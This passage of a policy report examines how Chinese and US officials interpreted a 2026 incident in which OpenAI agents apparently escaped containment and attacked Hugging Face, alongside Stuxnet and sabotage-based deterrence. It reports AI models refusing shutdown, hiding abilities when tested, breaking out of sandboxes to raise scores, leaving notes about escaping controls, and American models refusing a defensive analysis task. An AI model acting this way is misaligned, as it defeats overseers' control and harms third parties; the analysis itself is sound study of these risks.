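For lawyers, the entry uses two tests from international law for deciding when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it helps organise or plan the group's operations as well as funding or equipping the group. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. By these tests, OpenAI had something like overall control in July because it launched the agents and set their tasks, but it did not have effective control of the attack because nobody ordered it.

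The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who says Chinese speakers define loss of control in many different ways. The think tank adds that either government could use the lack of an agreed definition to avoid a deal. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites Qian's argument that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers describe this work in other terms.

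### Controllable by whom?

Officials often pair safety with control in the phrase 安全可控, "secure and controllable". The first half, 安全 (*anquan*), means both safety from accidents and security against enemies, so translators have to choose. In August, two newsletters translated the same sentence differently, Sinocism with "security threat" and ChinaTalk with "safety threat".

The second half does not specify who has control. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released standards that require companies to test their chatbots with at least 2,000 questions. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, asked a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI one of the sample questions, about Taiwan's democratisation. The model replied that Taiwan had no such process,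 an answer the regulator would count as safe.

China Media Project concludes that the Chinese state puts political control first, and for chatbots the evidence is good. But a model that avoids every forbidden subject can still break out of a sandbox. Two thousand questions about politics would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents were going to do. A Chinese official who calls a model "controllable" may therefore be describing a property that has little to do with whether humans could lose control of it.

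### What the official framework describes

China's main guidance on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, revises every September under the Cyberspace Administration. The first version, in 2024, already mentioned AI that might develop self-awareness beyond human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, went further and did not rule out "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", after which an AI system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control.

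The drafters also proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers regularly test their models for signs that control might fail. For extreme situations, they suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". They wanted emergency plans to stop an incident from growing.

Framework 2.0 is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat it as a fairly sincere account of what Chinese experts think. Its drafters included specialists from leading laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and the first version soon led to technical standards. The regulator released the second version at a domestic cybersecurity event, when it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. This is reasonable evidence that the document was not written only for diplomatic purposes.

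Framework 2.0 is weaker evidence that the Chinese state treats loss of control as a priority, because it covers nearly thirty risks and China's binding AI rules have mostly concerned political content. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked the problem as medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. Some scholars are more worried. Xue Lan, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, told an interviewer that loss of control was the most concerning of three categories of AI risk, according to Pekingnology.

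The next version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out two months after the Hugging Face attack. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes models that refused to shut down, models that hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and a model that broke out of isolation to raise its test score and 入侵外部真实系统 ("intruded into real external systems"). The framework cites industry reports and names no company, but the last example closely fits OpenAI's first account of the July attack.

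Elsewhere the drafters warn that an agent with a legitimate task may form an intention to attack on its own, and that weak sandboxes and poor monitoring can turn such behaviour into real damage. This combines the alignment and security readings, much as OpenAI did. The drafters list this behaviour among the ordinary technical faults of models, alongside made-up answers, but put the possibility of AI escaping human control altogether in a separate category, with AI's effects on society. The division roughly matches the two senses in the Tsinghua glossary.

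The same document also criticizes the United States, again without naming it. It objects that outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, and it lists export controls by "certain countries" among the risks to AI's supply chain. It also acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that a developer cannot repair every copy.

Like both earlier versions, Framework 3.0 also appeared in English, and Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), places its launch at the same domestic event as the year before. This weakens Thorbecke's argument that the English version shows the drafters were clearly addressing Western readers. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed on state television, described the new version as a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against, even though it is not law (interview reprinted in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*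 (2026)).

### A Chinese model to the rescue

President Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He spoke a day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and four days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so he cannot have been responding to the admission. His aim of keeping AI "always under human control" was already in Framework 2.0. Framework 3.0 then repeated his list of remedies, from monitoring to emergency response, almost word for word.

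*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this warning and earlier ones, including a Chinese ambassador's remark in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". MIRI wants governments to cooperate and selected encouraging statements. The list shows that senior officials have spoken this way for years, but it doesn't show how much weight they give the danger in private.

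State media took a different line after it became public whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company had analysed the attack with the help of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that its staff could run on their own machines after American models refused the task. On 23 July, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, in *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026), called the incident an "unprecedented AI runaway accident". The article compared it to the film *The Terminator*, but said that this time a Chinese AI had helped to resolve the situation.

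The same day, the Global Times, a party-owned newspaper, covered the story in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). A Chinese technology analyst told the newspaper that the case exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI. Much of the article was about markets. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, and Washington was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Another scholar, Liu Dian of Fudan University, used the case to argue that China and the United States should jointly monitor risks.

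"Rein in" exaggerates what GLM-5.2 did. A manager at Hugging Face told CNBC that the company had contained the attack "very quickly using this model", but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both reports of 26 August, found no evidence that open models had provided significant defence during the attack. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used the model mostly to work out afterwards what had happened. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), a column by a former state-television correspondent, has the same exaggeration in its headline. The Global Times took the phrase "rein in" from a Reuters report, so the exaggeration was not purely Chinese. The American models did refuse, and that is a fair argument for having a model that defenders can run themselves.

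Other coverage was calmer. On 29 August Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, summarised the investigations fairly neutrally. It stressed that nobody had told the agents to attack, and asked how to stop groups of agents from making one another more dangerous. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, advised companies to treat every agent as a potential insider threat. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, was struck by the agents' persistence, writing that an agent "only needs to never get tired". He rejected the idea that the main lesson was Chinese superiority.

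ChinaTalk, which translated these comments, also found state-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoting hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model". It cautions that the accounts need not have been acting on orders from above, since Chinese editors know that patriotic content is popular. The specialists' comments are better evidence of how Chinese professionals understood the attack, because the specialists also drew lessons for Chinese companies.

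### Threats and competitors

The most closely watched Chinese commentary of the summer was *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) ("Anthropic has caught the American disease"), published on 30 August, shortly before planned talks with Washington. It came from Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account often signals official thinking, though its posts are not government statements.

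The post's main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. China's industry ministry had warned that the tool contained a serious "backdoor" that sent users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. The author also cited complaints from developers and objected that, since 14 August, the tool had by default decided for itself which actions needed permission. An American safety researcher might have asked whether a tool with that much freedom would pursue the wrong goal. The Chinese author saw a company that wanted to know and decide more than its users, and a government that let it. The author conceded that backdoors can be removed, but wrote that "the real problem lies far beyond technology" (真正的问题远在技术之外).

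According to ChinaTalk's translation, the author then set two conditions for talks. Both sides would have to distinguish "what constitutes a genuine safety threat and what is merely technological competition", and the United States would have to show that any rules bound its own companies. The first condition is sensible in principle, and the Center for American Progress recommends starting from it, but the same event can involve both a safety threat and competition. For example, Anthropic's most capable models can find weaknesses in software, and keeping them from Chinese customers also protects an American lead.

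On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, for fear of losing control. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. In the headline of *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), Beijing Daily accused America's "tech right" of bringing out a "Cold War script" aimed at Chinese AI, though a Chinese reader might have taken the executives' statements as confirmation of Xi's warning.

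On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that spreading threat narratives, confrontation and unfair competition could only hinder AI governance, according to Xinhua's Russian service (*Распространение нарративов об угрозах со стороны искусственного интеллекта не отвечает интересам*, 2026). Thorbecke reports that Beijing calls some of the warnings "fearmongering". On the same day, TC260 released Framework 3.0. It states that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads.

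The two positions are compatible if the ministry was objecting to the people giving the warning and to what they wanted China to do. According to *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), an article in the nationalist outlet Guancha that drew on *The Guardian*, Amodei had said that America could slow down only to the extent that this did not let China catch up. A Chinese official could fully accept the warning about the danger and still refuse a slowdown on those terms.

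Xie (2026), a researcher at a state think tank, makes the complaint more carefully in *中国AI威胁论* ("The 'China AI threat' theory"). Xie accepts that military AI is dangerous and asks whether people judge the danger by how someone uses the technology or by who owns it. This good question applies equally to Chinese articles that blame an agent's escape on the American system.

### Why the readings differ

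Suspicion of American containment has the most direct evidence, because Chinese writers state it openly and did so before the July attack. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accused the company of advising Washington on how to hold back China's AI. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services and lobbied for limits on chip sales. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials also worry that somebody could use Anthropic's Mythos model against their country, a fear of AI that obeys its American owners, which is almost the opposite of loss of control.

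Commercial interest explains the emphasis on GLM-5.2 in July, when Chinese models were gaining customers and facing a possible ban. But government experts have also described the dangers of open models in two successive frameworks, and they would have left those dangers out if they had wanted only to promote Chinese products.

Ideology is harder to separate from the rest. The "American disease" in the CCTV-affiliated post is a mixture of private wealth, a saviour complex and a belief that American values should govern everyone's technology. Chinese officials would probably have written this about Anthropic whether or not any agent had escaped. But some of the distrust does not depend on communist theory. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that an earlier call for a pause came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell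 shares. Many American critics are suspicious of AI companies for the same kind of reason. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes that he trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone.

The party's fear of disorder, by contrast, gives it a reason to take loss of control seriously. Sheehan and Singer describe the worry as AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". The Center for American Progress argues that an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten the party's rule. It adds that party leaders probably expect such a system to come from a reckless American laboratory, because they believe they control China's own companies. This is plausible, but it is an American think tank's guess about what Chinese leaders believe, and the think tank quotes none of them to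 support it.

These motives lead to different predictions. If fear of containment matters most, official language about AI risk should soften or harden as American export controls change. If commercial interest matters most, enthusiasm for open models should continue despite new evidence that they are dangerous. If fear of disorder matters most, the party should impose binding limits on agents at home even when Washington does nothing. The yearly frameworks are modest evidence that the party fears disorder, but so far they are nonbinding guidance.

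The state's interpretation may also depend on its confidence. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth according to how strong the leadership thought the country was. A government that believes it is behind has less reason to restrain its companies. Thorbecke reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies debate, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up to "also feel the risks". Xu acknowledged the need for balance, but on this reasoning an American incident is evidence that Chinese companies are behind.

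The Chinese state has no single answer to whether the danger lies in AI or in American companies. The standards committee attributes it to how models behave, wherever they come from. State media mostly blame American companies, and the US government for letting them take risks. Xi has warned of loss of control without accusing anyone. He repeated to Donald Trump in September that AI must stay under human control, at a summit that also produced a channel for reporting AI incidents.

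### If the model were Chinese

Chinese models show some of the same behaviour. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox during security testing, according to the American company Frontier Security, and a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder warns that agents can be "untrustworthy". Thorbecke, who reports both, expects more serious cases as Chinese companies put more money into agents. Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data centre admitted in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular specialist testing of models' safeguards.

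We can only infer how state media would report a Chinese attack on the scale of July's. The Cyberspace Administration oversees both AI and what people may read online, so it would have power over coverage of a safety failure that it had to explain. It would probably prefer to describe a small failure as a security flaw that the company had repaired. After a large one, a careless company or a foreign saboteur would be easiest to blame. A comparison with *The Terminator* seems unlikely. China withheld early COVID-19 records, which is a reason to expect silence at first, though it might treat a software failure differently from an epidemic.

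An attack on a foreign victim would be difficult to keep quiet, because the victim might detect it without the developer's help, as Hugging Face did in OpenAI's case. Outside investigators with enough computing power could also download an open Chinese model and rerun the scenario, whereas OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the July attack. But a copy of the model would not show what had happened during a private test in Hangzhou or Beijing, and if the agents never left the company's network, people outside China might never learn of the incident.

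This limits what anyone can conclude from the shortage of reported Chinese incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese company had a serious escape last year, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard about it if so. Hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate only to about 44%. For an American company with the same starting estimate but an 80% chance of disclosure, hearing nothing would lower it to about 17%. A Chinese newspaper reader who sees reports of a dozen American escapes and no Chinese ones has therefore learned more about how much each country discloses than about whose agents are safer.

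## How does the US government interpret AI failures?

US officials disagree publicly about how to interpret AI failures. President Trump and his senior officials mostly describe AI danger as what hostile people, or China if it took the lead in AI, might do with the technology. State attorneys general treat the Hugging Face attack as a company's failure to take care. Several members of Congress from both parties also see it as a sign of worse to come. But the administration has sometimes acted much more strictly than its public statements suggest, and its strictest known action came a month before the attack.

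### Hands off, with exceptions

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced AI models. Companies can give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order explicitly does not require licensing. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, reports that supporters of the AI industry had delayed the order and changed it so that government review would not hold up new models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, later told a security conference that the drafters had tried not to make the order regulatory, according to CyberScoop (2026).

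Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which gives these dates, describes the result as a licensing system in practice, and the Center for American Progress agrees.

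Export controls are meant to keep a technology from the wrong people, so they do little about a model that misbehaves while its own developer is running it. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model, so neither a review before release nor a limit on customers would have stopped them.

A national security memorandum of 5 June committed the government to using the most capable AI models. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) supports that aim. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the government, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. If the reports were right, the public would see less of the evidence about AI at a time when officials were preparing to see more of it.

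### After the attack

*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was "monitoring" the incident two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by 5 August, officials were working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers were calling the strategy "ad-hoc". Johnson describes a second, unpublished agreement with the companies on testing before release, but attributes it only to "fast-moving events", so it is unclear whether the attack prompted it.

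The government's testing framework still has no process for reporting incidents to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that Congress has passed no law defining an AI incident or specifying who should investigate one.

On 8 September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, rejected a pause in AI development. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports him saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". On 21 September Trump compared the fear that "AI is going to kill us" to warnings about climate change, which he also considers false. He promised not to "stifle Growth", and wrote that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in" if necessary. He did not say which laws they would use or where the limit was.

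Most of this follows from views the administration held before July. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Officials had long argued that regulation would make the country lose its lead. They also tended to see the danger of AI as hostile use by others. In late August, Bessent previewed an international agenda that included keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", and before the September talks with China, the US side wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks.

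The July attack doesn't fit that picture well because both the attacking model and its victim were American, as Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. An official who expects the danger to come from a foreign enemy can accept this and still treat the attack as an industrial accident.

### Is there a federal investigation?

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a congressional investigation on 10 September as chair of a subcommittee that oversees disaster management. But no federal agency appears to have announced an investigation by early December. Hugging Face reportedly told the FBI about the attack in July, and the FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. In September, the Center for American Progress still found it unclear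 whether the federal government was investigating or would investigate.

The FBI's silence is weak evidence about whether it has opened a case, because it often declines to comment either way. A criminal case would also be hard to bring, because nobody is known to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that criminal statutes traditionally depend on proof of human intent (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

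The states have gone further than the federal government. On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). The records included notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena over whether weak safety controls and oversight had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

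*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that another subpoena came in November from Delaware's state Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier. California sued OpenAI on 16 November (Newsday, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

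### One attack, many remedies

Politicians proposed very different policies in response to the same facts. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI how its models had overcome their controls and why the company had apparently failed to notice in real time. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats sent letters pressing both companies for explanations and calling for hearings. Senators (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026) and the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act (news story, Office of Representative Ted Lieu website) made other proposals.

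| Who | What they emphasised | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley (Republican) | OpenAI's "reckless" handling of the test | Developers who pay for the damage their systems cause |
| Senator Van Hollen (Democrat) | The need for outside assessment of OpenAI's models | Access to the necessary information for federal cybersecurity agencies |
| Representatives Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | AI that escapes containment | Shutdown powers, incident reports and accredited auditors |
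| Senator Sanders (independent) | Technology that is escaping its makers' control | A ban on superintelligent AI, and a pause in advanced development until safety rules exist |
| Bonta (Democrat) | Missing safeguards | Changes at OpenAI, ordered by a court |
| Cairncross (administration) | Defenders' need for better tools | AI for defenders, quickly and at scale |

The attack can even serve as a reason for tighter limits on Chinese AI. OpenAI expects freely available models to match its agents' abilities soon, and many of the best ones are Chinese. On this argument, if a rich American laboratory could not contain such agents, the United States should do all it can to slow laboratories it cannot inspect. Bessent came close to saying this on 20 November, when he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (AsiaOne's *Trump,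 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad.

The argument has some force, since nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. But chip limits would not have prevented the July attack, and a longer American lead would keep the most capable agents in the country where that attack began. The November restrictions also followed a scandal about the chipmaker Nvidia and China, which explains their timing better than the attack four months earlier.

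The administration has also not treated Chinese models as the more urgent danger at home. Its testing framework exempts open models, including Chinese ones, and the Center for American Progress concludes that Chinese models face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones. The administration had considered acting against Chinese models, but American technology companies objected. In August, Cairncross was promoting American open models worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), and strict rules for open models would hinder that effort.

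### Do interests decide the reading?

The Treasury is responsible for the economy, so it has reason to prefer an interpretation of AI failures that requires neither a new regulator nor slower investment. Bessent told Congress that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", which he called the best way to guarantee safety. Liability suits an attack like July's, where the damage was small enough for the company to pay, although a non-profit group that sued OpenAI in September wanted a court order, not money. It would work badly for loss of control, because no company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale and some victims might not be alive to sue. Barack Obama objected that the government does not leave the safety of airlines, drugs or food to lawsuits.

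The Commerce Department administers export controls, so it can act most easily on dangers that involve foreigners. It would also gain from a more alarming interpretation of AI failures, since the Kill Switch bill would have it accredit auditors and create a new post to oversee AI security.

Less is known about the intelligence agencies. The June order gave a role to the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones. Agents that can take over a company's servers in half a day threaten the systems it protects and might help it break into others. The agency presumably prefers secure handling and secrecy to a slowdown, but it has not published its view of the July attack.

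In Congress, committee chairs can hold hearings, while minority members mostly write letters. Both gain attention from an alarming case. State attorneys general must rely on existing laws. A consumer protection case requires showing that a company failed or misled its customers, so their lawyers look for missing safeguards. They might make the same argument in court even if they privately feared much worse.

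The interests of these bodies therefore predict fairly well which remedies they favour. Most favour something that they could carry out themselves or that would demand little of them. Their interests predict their beliefs less well, because an observer can usually find an interest to match whatever an official says. The Commerce Department, for instance, could benefit from either alarm or calm about AI failures.

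Officials who act against their apparent interests provide a better test. Fifteen Republican attorneys general and a Republican senator pursued a company that a Republican president wanted to encourage. Bessent opposed a liability exemption that he said the AI companies wanted. An administration that dislikes regulation took two American products off the market. Party loyalty and industry lobbying would have led them to do the opposite in each case. Hawley's earlier views explain his conduct better, since well before the attack he had co-sponsored a bill on AI systems that exceed their intended scope.

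### Who changed position?

In June, Treasury Secretary Bessent named China's progress as the biggest risk. On 16 September, eight days after ruling out a pause, he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, in *Scoop*). In October he criticised AI "alarmism" but accepted that cooperation was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by 10 November he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

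This is a change in what Bessent was willing to discuss with China, but the attack may not have caused it. The September talks followed up on Trump and Xi's May summit, which took place two months before the attack. Bessent's position on slowing down at home did not change.

Hawley's alarm also had several sources, so nobody can separate the effect of the attack from the effect of AI researchers' warnings. His letter to OpenAI cited three Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that Hawley used such warnings to support his inquiry. Another researcher had resigned from Anthropic in the same week.

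Policy may have moved so little for a simpler reason, which is that officials accepted the danger but concluded that stopping alone would achieve too little. Suppose a senator puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if both countries race, 8% if only the United States stops, and 2% if both stop. The senator would give up America's lead only if doing so cut the risk by at least five percentage points. Stopping alone cuts it by two, so the senator votes against it. If the July attack doubles the estimates to 20%, 16% and 4%, stopping alone cuts the risk by four points, and the senator still votes against it. A joint pause would now cut the risk by sixteen points instead of eight.

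The senator is twice as worried as before but still votes the same way on a unilateral pause. An observer who wants to know whether officials take the danger seriously should therefore look at how hard they try to arrange joint restraint.

This explanation fits well with what two senators said at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, saw the country as caught "between a rock and a hard place" because China might not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but said that "we're not going to see China pause". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so heavily would let rogue agents loose in its economy. He is probably right, but China could suppress misbehaving agents at home and still race to build better ones. His challenge still shows that Ernst's claim is a testable forecast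 about China.

The explanation only partly fits Bessent. He gave China's refusal as his reason, but someone who believed that would want to ask China directly, as the Center for American Progress urged him to do in September. Reuters reported before the talks that the US side had instead suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves". The explanation does not fit Trump, because he disputes the danger itself. In September he agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents but was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken American leadership.

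### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration mostly attributes the danger to others, above all China, while its critics in Congress and the states attribute it to American companies. Chinese state media also blame American companies. China's standards committee comes closest to treating the technology itself as the source of danger, in a public but non-binding document. The American testing framework appears to have more practical force, but the government keeps it secret, so Chinese officials cannot tell whether their American counterparts treat a model's own behaviour as a risk.

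Each government has reason to look for the danger abroad. It would be awkward for Trump's officials to admit that the country's most successful companies are a source of danger, or for Chinese officials to admit that a system they call controllable might not be. Yet Hawley's complaint that OpenAI was "reckless" is close to what Chinese commentators wrote about American laboratories. Both governments also fear that caution will make them fall behind, and both have so far preferred guidance and private arrangements with companies to a binding public law on agents.

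In September, the US and China agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using their new channel. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That agreement limits what commanders may delegate to AI, but it does not cover agents that take on tasks nobody delegated to them, as OpenAI's did in July.

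## Could an AI accident be mistaken for an attack, or an attack for an accident?

Before Washington or Beijing can report an AI accident through their new channel, someone has to decide it was an accident. A government that blames a rival for its own company's failure may retaliate against a country that did nothing, and that country may strike back. If the government instead blames its own engineers for a rival's sabotage, they will repair a fault while the saboteur keeps access to their systems.

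In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the system used no machine learning and warns that a future Petrov might trust an AI system too much to doubt it.

The July attack could have caused a similar scare if its victim had been Chinese. Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had broken in, and OpenAI did not know that they were its own. If a Chinese cloud company had found hundreds of coordinated intruders on its servers and Beijing had asked Washington about them, American officials would have truthfully denied ordering an attack. They might also have denied that any American company was involved, because no company had told them otherwise. If so, that second denial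 would have looked like a lie when OpenAI came forward a week later.

How sure a government should be before it retaliates depends on what each error would cost. Let $F$ be the harm from retaliating against an innocent rival and $M$ the harm from letting real sabotage pass. If $p$ is the probability of sabotage, retaliation does less expected harm only when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If wrongful retaliation would do four times as much harm as missed sabotage, the government should be at least 80% sure. If officials believe that missed sabotage could cost them the whole AI race, they might judge it nine times as harmful as wrongful retaliation, and the threshold falls to 10%. The same ambiguous log files would then justify retaliation, though nobody has learned anything new about who was responsible. (Governments can also investigate and wait, which the formula leaves out.)

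### A thousand broken centrifuges

The best-known case of sabotage that looked like ordinary faults is Stuxnet, malicious software apparently aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant separated uranium isotopes in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak.

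Iran's centrifuges often broke in normal use. Officials close to the IAEA, which inspected the plant, said that as many as 10% could fail in a normal year. That would be about 870 machines, or roughly 180 in the ten weeks or so when the worst trouble seems to have occurred. Losing 1,000 was far outside the usual range, but a bad batch of parts might have had the same effect. The plant had already been running poorly for months, and its output of enriched uranium rose during the losses, which helped to hide them.

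Albright and colleagues seriously considered ordinary explanations for the trouble at the plant. Most of it was in one section, which Iran might have filled with badly made or badly assembled centrifuges. But this did not explain why the machines had taken so long to fail, and an older section had run fairly well. Stuxnet was a better explanation. It appeared designed to make more centrifuges fail while hiding from the operators, who would have had good reason to keep looking for faulty parts.

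It is unclear when Iran's engineers worked out the cause. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, and that Iran had stopped it before it did any harm. Within days, and most of a year after the losses, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

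An earlier version of Stuxnet went unexplained for much longer. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it was apparently active by late 2007, but the security company Symantec worked out its method only around the beginning of 2013. It could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

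Discovering the attack also did psychological damage. David Albright told CBS News that the attack had "hit their confidence" and would make Iran's leaders feel more vulnerable. An engineer at Natanz who had once mistaken sabotage for faulty parts now had reason to suspect sabotage even when the parts were simply faulty.

### Peace through sabotage

Some strategists expect the great powers to threaten one another's AI projects in a similar way, and think these threats could keep the peace. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

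The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is that a country with sole control of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, might dominate all the others, so its rivals would try to stop the project before it succeeded. They might start by covertly sabotaging training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and escalate as far as physical attacks on data centres. If every country expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation after an attack, MAIM depends on sabotage before a rival succeeds.

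Fear of losing control is also part of the case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which suggests that states may threaten sabotage by default, predicts that fear of a rival's misaligned AI would be one motive for sabotage. A government worried about loss of control abroad might therefore cause AI failures there, making it harder for the engineers who handle them to tell whether their own systems are controllable.

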